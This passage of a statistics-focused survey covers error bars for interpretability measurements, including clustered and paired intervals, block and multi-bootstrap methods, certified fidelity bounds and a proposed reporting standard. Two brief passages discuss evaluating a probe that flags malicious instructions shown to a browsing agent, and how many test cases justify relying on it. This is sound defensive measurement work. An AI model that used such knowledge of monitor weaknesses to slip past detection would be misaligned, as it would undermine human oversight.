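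Resampling whole clusters fails for the same reason. In Qiu's tests, nominal 95% intervals from resampled templates contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. Intervals from resampled software projects contained it 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Estimating ρ from other data and multiplying the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect worked better. On the sets with few sources, these intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. But estimating ρ required problems from about 15 separate source questions, and estimates from six were much less reliable.

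Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, faced the same problem on the names task. Early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the outputs of heads that seemed to cause this with average outputs, and checked whether the right name gained on both the repeated name and an unrelated third name. The gain was clearly above zero in all four models when they resampled name pairs, but in only two when they resampled templates first and then name pairs within them.

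The evaluation had only three or four templates, so Dahiya and Blondin reported both kinds of interval. Even the wider intervals may be too narrow, because resampling three templates understates the variance between them by a third on average.

### Two methods on the same prompts

To compare two circuits or two probes on the same prompts, the researcher should calculate the difference d on each prompt and then the standard error of its average, √(variance of d / n). The variance of d is

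variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose two circuits average 0.80 and 0.85 on the same 100 prompts, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. Their separate 95% intervals are about 0.74 to 0.86 and 0.79 to 0.91, which overlap. But the variance of the per-prompt difference is 0.09 + 0.09 − 0.144 = 0.036, so the average difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.019 and a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.09, which excludes zero. An unpaired comparison would need five times as many prompts for the same precision.

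If the prompts come in clusters, the clustered formula applies to the differences. For more than two methods, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses a single statistical model with random effects for questions or clusters. This model gives Miller's formulas when there are only two methods.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how much pairing helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison of two models typically needs a gap of 11 percentage points for statistical significance. A paired comparison needs 8, or 2 to 4 if each model answers every problem many times and the researcher averages the results.

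Averaging repeated answers removes the randomness of the answers but not of the choice of problems. A patching study has no random answers, but it often draws a random corrupted partner for each clean prompt. With K partners per prompt, the variance of the average effect is

(variance between prompts + variance between partners / K) / n

Extra partners therefore stop helping once the second term is small.

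Miller also gives a formula for planning a paired study. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of d / δ²

With the variance of 0.036 above, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 113 independent prompts. If each template supplies ten prompts and ρ for the differences is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the study needs about 317 prompts, or 32 templates. One prompt from each of 113 templates would give the same precision.

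### Blocks of tokens

Neighbouring tokens in a text are rarely independent observations. For the autoregressive process described earlier, with coefficient φ, an average over n tokens is as precise as an average over about n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent values. With φ = 0.95, an average over 1,000 tokens is only as precise as one over about 26 independent values.

The block bootstrap allows for this by redrawing whole stretches of text:

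1. Cut the sequence into consecutive blocks.
2. Draw blocks with replacement until the new sequence is as long as the original.
3. Recompute the statistic, repeat many times, and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

The block bootstrap preserves correlations within blocks but breaks them between blocks, so short blocks understate the error. With φ = 0.95, the standard error would be about 40% too small for blocks of 20 tokens (about one timescale) and about 10% too small for blocks of 100 tokens. Longer blocks reduce this problem but leave fewer blocks to redraw. With many documents, a researcher can use each document as a block.

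Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, did the equivalent for a probe meant to detect malicious instructions shown to a web-browsing agent. Their test set had about 200 ordinary steps from 20 browsing sessions, and they resampled the sessions instead of the steps. Like the probe intervals described earlier, their intervals hold the trained probe and the data split fixed.

The intervals also don't account for the possibility that the score measures something other than what it is taken to measure. The probe had an AUC of 0.998 for separating screens with a malicious banner from ordinary screens. But when Li and colleagues compared malicious banners with banners of scrambled text, the interval for the AUC included 0.5, so the probe may mostly have detected that a banner was present.

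### Prompts and training seeds

For a claim about a training procedure, the error bars must also cover the variation between training runs. If R runs use the same n prompts, the variance of the average effect is approximately

variance between runs / R + variance between prompts / n

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 between runs and 0.6 between prompts. With five runs and 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.136, and 100,000 prompts would lower it only to 0.134. With a single run, the variance between runs still contributes to the error, but the data provide no way to estimate it.

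Dahiya and Blondin tested nine more versions of Pythia-160M that differed in seed, data order or starting weights. At the point in training where each did worst, replacing the second mention of the repeated name with a different name raised the logit difference by 1.08 on average, with a range of 0.58 to 1.51. Treating each run as one observation gives a 95% interval of about 0.86 to 1.29 for the average across such runs, with the prompts held fixed.

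*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduced the multi-bootstrap, which accounts for variation from both training runs and test examples. Each resample redraws the runs and, separately, the examples, then averages over all combinations of the two. The paper used 25 runs of BERT to compare two ways of reducing gender bias by altering the training text. The p-value for the difference was 0.005 when only the runs were redrawn, 0.053 when only the examples were redrawn, and 0.132 when both were.

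### Small samples and scores near 0 or 1

The multiplier of 1.96 gives a 95% interval if the average is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this in simulations with a known true accuracy. With 100 items, the normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with smaller samples they contained it less often.

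The bootstrap also performed poorly. If a probe classifies all 30 test items correctly, the usual formula for an accuracy gives a standard error of zero. Every bootstrap sample also scores 100%, so both intervals shrink to a single point. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 30 correct answers out of 30, the Wilson interval with z = 1.96 runs from 89% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely gives almost the same range. Its endpoints are the 2.5% and 97.5% points of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number of correct answers and 1 + the number of wrong answers.

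For clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. The simulations drew the true accuracies from the distribution that the Bayesian methods assumed, which gave those methods an advantage. When Bowyer and colleagues changed that distribution, Bayesian coverage was generally still no worse than that of intervals based on a normal approximation.

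Miller recommends confidence intervals based on the normal distribution and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. This is reasonable with thousands of independent questions, but probe studies often have far fewer independent examples. For a small sample of continuous scores, such as average effects for ten templates, the t distribution is a better choice unless a few extreme values dominate. The bootstrap is useful for ratios, AUCs and other complicated statistics if there are enough independent units to resample.

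### What the intervals leave out

| Interval | Variation included | Variation left out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Prompts, if independent | Shared templates, training runs |
| Clustered | Templates and the prompts in them | Training runs, other kinds of template |
| Paired | Prompts, for the difference between methods | Templates, unless clustered; training runs |
| Block bootstrap | Stretches of text or documents | Training runs, other text collections |
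| Multi-bootstrap | Prompts and training runs | Other architectures and training data |

None of these intervals accounts for bias, and more data can make them less likely to contain the true value. If an estimate has a bias of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.02, its 95% interval contains the true value about 83% of the time. With four times as much data, this falls to 48%, and with 25 times as much, to about 0.1%.

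Using a single judge has a similar effect, because every score shares that judge's errors. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that ordinary confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew. In two applications, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Automated feature descriptions depend on the same choices.

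### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, provides intervals whose guarantee holds at any sample size, even if the researcher watches the results arrive. Each test must give a score Y between 0 and 1. The estimand is

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where the average covers inputs X and interventions I from stated distributions. For a simplified network, Y is 1 when it disagrees with the original under the same intervention, and fidelity is 1 − θ. For patching, Y is the recovery clipped to between 0 and 1, with the bias that clipping causes.

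If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

|estimate − θ| ≤ √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

An error of at most ε therefore requires n ≥ log(2/δ)/(2ε²). For ±0.05 at 95% confidence, this is log(40)/0.005, or 738 tests after rounding up. The normal approximation would need at most 385, but Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It does require independent tests, so tests built from ten templates can support a guarantee only about the prompts those templates produce.

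A confidence interval designed for a fixed sample size is not valid if the researcher checks the results along the way and uses them to decide when to stop. Each check is another chance for random error to look like an effect, and stopping at that point leaves the error in the reported result. If the true effect is zero and the researcher runs an ordinary 5% test at ten equally spaced points, stopping at the first significant result, the false positive rate is about 19%.

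A confidence sequence gives one interval for every sample size, and the intervals all contain θ at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Asiaee builds one by allowing an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at the nth test. These probabilities add up to δ over all n, so the researcher can stop testing at any time. After 5,000 tests the half-width is 0.046, compared with 0.019 for a sample size fixed in advance.

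### Betting against a proposed average

Hoeffding intervals are wide because they ignore how much the scores actually vary. Asiaee's preferred method imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a proposed mean m. Each test multiplies the money by

1 + λ(Y − m)

where the gambler chooses λ, between −0.5 and 0.5, from the earlier results. If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The 95% interval contains every m against which the gambler has stayed below 20.

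Consistent scores make a wrong m easy to reject. If every test scores 1 and m is 0.9, the largest bet multiplies the money by 1.05 each time, so the money passes 20 after 62 tests. In Asiaee's experiments, certifying a fidelity of 0.90 for a network with nothing removed took 64 tests with betting and 889 with the Hoeffding sequence. Betting typically reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30. This reduction is relative to a very conservative baseline, whose 95% intervals contained the true value in all 500 repetitions of each coverage check.

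The betting intervals still contained the true value 96.6% of the time when Asiaee checked them every ten tests and stopped as soon as they excluded a chosen value.

### Searching for failures without biasing the average

A researcher may want to spend more tests on interventions that seem likely to fail. A plain average would then exaggerate the failure rate. Asiaee draws a share α of the tests from a distribution aimed at failures and the rest from the target distribution, then multiplies each score by

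weight = probability under the target distribution / probability under the mixture

Suppose suspicious interventions make up 10% of the target distribution, and the extra tests, a fraction α = 0.3 of all tests, all go to them. Suspicious interventions then make up 37% of the tests. Each of those tests gets a weight of 0.1/0.37 = 0.27, and each of the others gets 0.9/0.63 = 1.43. The weighted average is unbiased for the original estimand, and no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α).

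In practice the weighting saved little. Asiaee compared plain random sampling with weighted sampling that learned from earlier failures, using five seeds. Showing that a poor network's fidelity was below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests with random sampling and 118 with weighted sampling, although weighted sampling was faster on three of the five seeds. Showing that a good network's fidelity was at least 0.90 took a median of 1,217 tests with random sampling and 3,800 with weighted sampling.

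### Certified circuits and compressed networks

Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the names task in GPT-2 Small and estimated recovery at 0.959 to 0.972. After 2,000 tests, the betting method gave lower bounds of 0.953 to 0.966, while the Hoeffding half-width was about 0.070. Certifying that the full 13-head circuit's recovery was at least 0.90 took 102 tests with betting and 1,875 with Hoeffding.

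The three Name Movers alone had an estimated recovery of 0.964, so these results give little reason to prefer the larger circuits. A paired comparison on the same prompts would be a better test of whether the extra heads help.

For the image classifier, Asiaee compressed a layer of 512 units to 64, 128 or 256 units by four methods. When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, none of the 12 compressed networks reached a certified fidelity of 0.90. The best was the one with 69% agreement described earlier, and its interval, with a half-width of 0.046, lies well below 0.90. When the chance of swapping was 10%, several did reach 0.90. For a 256-unit network made by a method that merges units, certifying a fidelity of 0.95 took 342 tests using betting and 9,849 using Hoeffding.

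A certified interval doesn't show whether the experiment worked as intended. After one pruning method kept 384 of the 512 units, the pruned network agreed with the original only 10% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. Removing the same number of units at random gave 98.8% agreement. The difference may come from a fault in the pruning or in how the experiment matched interventions between the two networks, but more tests would only narrow the interval around 10%.

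## A proposed standard for reporting uncertainty

A reader can learn little from a patching effect or a probe accuracy without knowing the sample, the comparison and the choices behind it. Several researchers have proposed rules for reporting this information, mostly in 2026. Each set covers one kind of measurement or error, and some have much stricter numerical thresholds than others.

### Current reporting practice

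Méloux and colleagues write, without counting papers, that researchers seldom report uncertainty estimates or stability analyses for circuits. Conferences have tried to change this with checklists. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes one with a question about error bars. Under the checklist's guidelines, authors should name the source of variation the bars cover, explain the calculation, and say whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. The experimenters answered "yes" because they had run three seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation.

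If results from different seeds follow a normal distribution, the mean of three runs plus or minus one standard deviation contains the true average only about 77% of the time. A 95% interval would be about 2.5 times as wide, and it would still account only for variation between seeds.

Reporting habits can change. In 2019 the journal *eNeuro* began asking neuroscientists for effect sizes with intervals, alongside or instead of hypothesis tests. Calin-Jageman and Cumming (2019), in *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience*, illustrated the policy with an experiment in which 35 people took caffeine and 38 took a placebo before a memory test. The original paper reported a significant improvement, with p = 0.049. The same data give an improvement of 31%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 62%. Both results come from the same calculation, but only the interval shows how little the experiment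 established about the size of the effect. Calin-Jageman and Cumming also report that by 2019 most papers in top psychology journals included intervals.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers on circuits, autoencoders, probes and related methods for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect supports a causal claim. One such assumption in a patching study is that the patch does not activate a parallel pathway that normally does nothing. They found no section listing the assumptions in any of the papers. Six papers discussed some assumptions and four discussed none. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so in part.

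Lin and Liu's larger audit, of 30 papers, is weaker evidence. It found no dedicated section in any of them, but the two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, and abstracts are unlikely to mention such a section. The coders also often disagreed. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for 57% of papers, compared with about 42% expected by chance. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. The ten-paper audit used the main texts, but it had one coder and a hand-picked sample, so neither audit shows how common the problem is in the field.

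### What existing proposals require

The proposals in the table below come from work on different measurements. The most demanding is Bugaud's Predict-Intervene-Validate pipeline, from *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. The researcher registers a prediction before generating the test data, intervenes on the proposed mechanism with suitable controls, and then tests the claim under new conditions without retuning anything.

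| Proposal | Applies to | What researchers report | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Circuits | Overlap and circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap datasets; effects of settings and corruption strength | Mean Jaccard index above 0.8 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Feature descriptions | Text collection, sampling method, number of draws, explainer, one stability score | ICC of at least 0.5; top-k overlap at least twice chance |
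| Asiaee | Intervention scores | Input and intervention distributions, score, confidence sequence, any weighted sampling, any correction for multiple comparisons | None |
| Kadu and colleagues | Patching effects | Mechanisms considered, internal states reached, tested conditions, numerical noise | Set by each study in advance |
| Bugaud | Mechanisms in populations of networks | Registered prediction, controlled intervention, test under new conditions | Set by each study in advance |
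| Lin and Liu | Causal claims | Type of claim, identification strategy, numbered assumptions, a test or possible counter-evidence for each, consequences if they fail | None |

The 0.8 threshold for circuits is strict. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.8 share 89% of their edges. If resampling replaces one edge of a ten-edge circuit, the index is 9/11, or 0.82, but if it replaces two, the index drops to 8/12, or 0.67. A circuit would therefore fail if its last few edges were nearly tied with edges left out, even if the choice between them hardly affects the output. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report a circuit below the threshold with caveats rather than discard it.

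The thresholds for feature descriptions are lenient. If true scores and measurement errors are both normally distributed, an ICC of 0.5 means that the feature with the higher true score also gets the higher measured score in only 75% of random pairs. This rises to 85% at an ICC of 0.8 and 90% at 0.9. The overlap rule is even weaker. Two random top-ten lists from 250 features share 0.4 features on average, so lists that share about 0.8 would reach twice the chance level. Passing is some evidence against chance, but a top-ten list that keeps fewer than one of its members is not reliable. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their check as a minimum condition for comparison.

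The reliability a study needs depends on how its result will be used, so critics can fairly call any universal threshold arbitrary. Choosing a single feature to steer a model requires reliable scores for individual features. Those scores can be much less reliable when the goal is to compare the average of 250 features in one autoencoder with the average of 250 in another. Reporting the value itself, such as an ICC of 0.4, instead of only "failed the stability check" lets readers judge whether the scores are reliable enough for their purpose.

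Every checklist is also incomplete. For example, the checklist for feature descriptions has a field for the model that writes the descriptions but none for the model that scores them. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only one scoring model, but they cite earlier work in which smaller scoring models gave lower scores.

Asiaee requires researchers to state which score they used, but an interval for one score does not show how much the result depends on the choice of score. In one of Asiaee's experiments, the fidelity of a simplified image network was 0.674 when measured by matching answers and 0.578 when measured by KL divergence limited to a fixed range, and the two intervals did not overlap. Each unit in that test had a 50% chance of being swapped. When the chance was 20% or less, the choice of score made no detectable difference. Asiaee therefore recommends reporting results for both weak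 and strong interventions.

Méloux and colleagues make a similar recommendation about corruption strength. They corrupted GPT-2 Small's inputs with nine noise levels, from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits varied most at about 0.2. A study that used only one noise level would not show how this variation depends on noise. *FlyHack* (2026) studied a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of real neurons. Even with the wiring fixed, the circuits that met the study's criterion varied with how the experimenter represented them and which trained copy of the model they came from. The paper recommends naming the model family, intervention, circuit representation and trained copy in every claim.

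Registering hypotheses in advance shows how many of them failed, which an interval does not. Bugaud tested 15 hypotheses about small recurrent networks against thresholds set in advance, and 13 failed. Blind predictions on 300 new networks reached an AUC of 0.97. This design requires training many networks, which takes too much compute for most language models. Researchers who study one released model can still register predictions about new prompts, as Kadu and colleagues did when they tested whether a head's effect carries over. They also disclosed two other registered hypotheses that had failed.

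### Nine items to report

The following standard is a new synthesis of these proposals and of the errors described in earlier sections. No journal or conference has adopted it. It asks researchers to:

1. State the estimand, meaning the score, the population of inputs, the intervention and the model or models that the claim covers. For a causal claim, list the assumptions that connect it to the score.
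2. Give the unit of replication, such as a template, document or training run, and the number of units as well as the number of prompts or tokens.
3. Report an interval and name the sources of variation it covers.
4. Name the null, which is the result to expect if the claim is false, and compute it with the same selection of layers or components as the main result.
5. Count the comparisons, including abandoned components, scores, prompts and settings, and explain how the reported result came to be chosen.
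6. Report repeatability by redoing the steps that should not matter to the claim and measuring how much the scores or rankings change.
7. Test the estimator on data with a known answer, such as simulated activations with a chosen timescale or a network compiled from a known program.
8. Vary the main choices one at a time and give the result for each.
9. Release the score of every prompt, feature or run, labelled with its template, document or seed.

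Most of the items need little or no extra computation. Researchers already have the scores for single prompts when they calculate an average, so calculating the interval takes seconds. Storing a score for each of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges on 1,000 prompts takes about 130 megabytes. With that file, anyone can resample the prompts, average the scores again and select a new circuit without running the network. This works for methods that score all edges first and then apply a cutoff, but a program like ACDC has to run again on each resampled dataset.

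Proving that a score exceeds a threshold can take many more tests, especially if the true value is close to the threshold. Asiaee's betting method needed at most 118 tests to show that each circuit for the names task had a recovery of at least 0.90. To show a recovery of at least 0.95, it needed 357 tests for a circuit with an estimated recovery of 0.972 and 1,545 for one with 0.959.

A small pilot study can predict how much computation is needed to resolve a claim about a mechanism. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) proposes that researchers run such a pilot, then register the claim together with its computing budget, as in a clinical trial. For a population of models, the hardest cases account for most of the computation, and the share of claims left unresolved shrinks only with the inverse square root of the budget, so halving that share would take four times as much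 computation. Researchers who exhaust their budget should be able to report "unresolved" as their result.

The standard does not require p-values, because some effects are too large to need a significance test. Bugaud's interventions broke the proposed mechanism in all 393 cases, and the accompanying p-value of less than 10⁻⁴² adds nothing useful to that count. The null still matters when sampling error is negligible, because a large effect can come from something other than what the study meant to measure. The banner probe described earlier had an AUC of 0.998 and needed no significance test, but it did need a better comparison.

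The hardest objection is that researchers can report a very narrow interval around a score that does not support their claim. Lin and Liu discuss a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues in which patching along a direction thought to represent a feature changed the model's behaviour as expected, but activating an orthogonal direction in the same subspace produced the same change. Using more prompts would have made the estimates of both effects more precise, but would not have shown which direction the network normally uses. Asiaee also separates estimating a quantity from identifying a mechanism, and offers guarantees only for the estimate.

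No reporting standard can solve this problem, partly because researchers have no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general (*High-Dimensional Statistics*, 2026). The review suggests borrowing from regression and measuring the share of a model's behaviour that a circuit explains, but that share would again depend on the chosen inputs and interventions. The standard can still keep claims close to the measurements. For example, a researcher who finds that replacing a head's output lowers the logit difference by 1.2 needs further assumptions to claim that the head moves the name to the output, and item 1 requires the researcher to list them.

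### Three levels of evidence

Applying all nine items to every early observation would waste a lot of work and could settle the question too early. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes principles for drawing conclusions about mechanisms and advises researchers to return to them as evidence accumulates instead of treating them as a static checklist. One principle is that the unit of explanation, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, is itself a hypothesis. Requiring researchers to fix the estimand at the start would prevent them from revising that choice.

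The standard therefore has three levels:

| Item | Exploratory finding | Comparison between methods | Safety decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimand | One sentence, open to revision | The same for every method | Fixed in advance for the model and inputs in actual use |
| Unit and sample size | Both stated | Enough units to detect a difference that matters | Planned from the largest acceptable error |
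| Interval | Approximate | For the paired difference | Covers every source of variation in the claim |
| Null | Named | A simple method with equal tuning | Several rival explanations |
| Comparisons | Rough count | Full count for each method | Registered plan and fresh data |
| Repeatability | Optional | New samples, and new seeds if the method involves training | Repeated by an independent team |
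| Known answer | Optional | The same test for every method | Planted examples of the failure in question |
| Main choices | Optional | Those that could reverse the ranking | Includes the least favourable plausible setting |
| Per-item scores | Kept | Released | Released, or given to an outside evaluator if confidential |

An exploratory finding needs only a sentence or two of extra reporting, and researchers may change the score, the prompts or the question as they work. In return, they should label the finding as exploratory, and nobody should treat it as established until a test on new data confirms it. Researchers can make that test easier by setting aside some prompts before they start exploring.

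A comparison should test each method with the same prompts, the same number of settings to try and the same null. Otherwise, one method may win because its inventors tuned it for longest. A claim that one autoencoder design beats another also needs several trained copies of each, because a difference between two single copies could come from their random seeds.

Safety decisions need a threshold set according to the harm an error would cause. Suppose a developer will rely on a probe to flag malicious instructions only if it misses at most 1% of them. The developer must then show that the upper end of the confidence interval for the miss rate is below 1%. With no misses, this takes 299 independent test cases at 95% confidence, because a probe that missed 1% would get through 299 cases without a miss only 5% of the time. If the probe misses one case, the developer needs 473. If all the cases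 come from 20 templates, neither number is enough, because the cases are not independent. Finding no statistically significant problem is not sufficient either, because a small enough test will nearly always find none.

Choosing 1% instead of 0.5% still involves judgement, but the developer can defend the choice by citing the consequences of a miss. Méloux and colleagues warn that unstable estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. The decision should therefore use the unfavourable end of the interval and the least favourable plausible setting, instead of the central estimate from the setting that worked best.

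A checklist can also turn into boilerplate, as Lin and Liu acknowledge. They want reviewers to separate substantive assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. Releasing per-item scores would help, because anyone could then check a vague claim of robustness by recomputing the interval by template and seeing whether it still excludes zero.

### One patching claim, rewritten

Here is an invented claim in the form in which many papers would report it:

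> Patching head A lowers the logit difference by 1.2.

At the exploratory level, the same researchers might have written this after their first search:

> We tested all 144 heads on 200 prompts from ten templates, and head A had the largest effect. Replacing its output with the one it produces on a sentence with three unrelated names lowered the logit difference by 1.5 (95% interval 1.1 to 1.9, computed by template). The median head had an effect of 0.02. We tried two corruptions and two scores. The interval does not correct for choosing the top head, so the true effect is probably smaller.

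The full report uses new templates:

> In GPT-2 Small, replacing head A's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names lowers logit(correct name) − logit(repeated name) by an estimated 1.20 on average (95% interval 1.04 to 1.36). The average is over all gift sentences that our template rules can produce, with both name orders equally common. The interval treats each of 40 templates as one observation, with 20 prompts per template and a standard deviation of 0.5 between template averages. It covers one trained network. We chose head A from 144 heads on ten other templates, after trying two corruptions and two scores. On the new templates, the other 11 heads in its layer had average effects between −0.1 and 0.2. Between two halves of the new templates, the ICC of the head effects was 0.95 for all heads and 0.70 for the 20 heads that ranked highest in the first search. Replacing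 head A's output with itself changed nothing. In 1,000 simulated studies with a true effect of 1.2, our interval contained the true value 947 times. The effect was 1.7 when the correct name came first and 0.7 when it came second. It was 2.4 when the corrupted sentence reversed the roles of the two names. We claim only that the three-name replacement lowers the logit difference. Claiming that head A is the only route for the name would require that no backup head compensates for the patch, which we have not tested. The supplement gives the scores of all 800 prompts.

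The estimate is still 1.2, but a reader can now see that the first search overestimated the effect by 0.3 and that the head matters more than twice as much in one name order as in the other. The ICC of 0.70 is also a reason not to read much into the exact order of the strongest heads. In a short paper, the first paragraph could go in the main text and the rest in an appendix.

The same approach works for other measurements. In these one-line templates, the words in italics are blanks to fill in:

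| Measurement | Template |
|---|---|
| Probe | On *number* held-out *groups*, the probe for *property* at *layer* had an AUC of *score* (*interval*), against *score* for shuffled labels with the layer chosen in the same way and *score* for a classifier that used only surface features. |
| Timescale | In *number* documents cut to *length* tokens, *unit* had a timescale of *number* tokens (*interval*) after subtracting *type of mean*, and the same procedure returned *number* on simulated data with a true timescale of *number*. |
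| Feature score | Over *number* draws of *number* examples from *text collection*, descriptions of *number* features by *explainer* had a mean *type of score* of *value* (*interval*) from *scorer*, with an ICC of *value* across draws and a mean of *value* for a network with random weights. |
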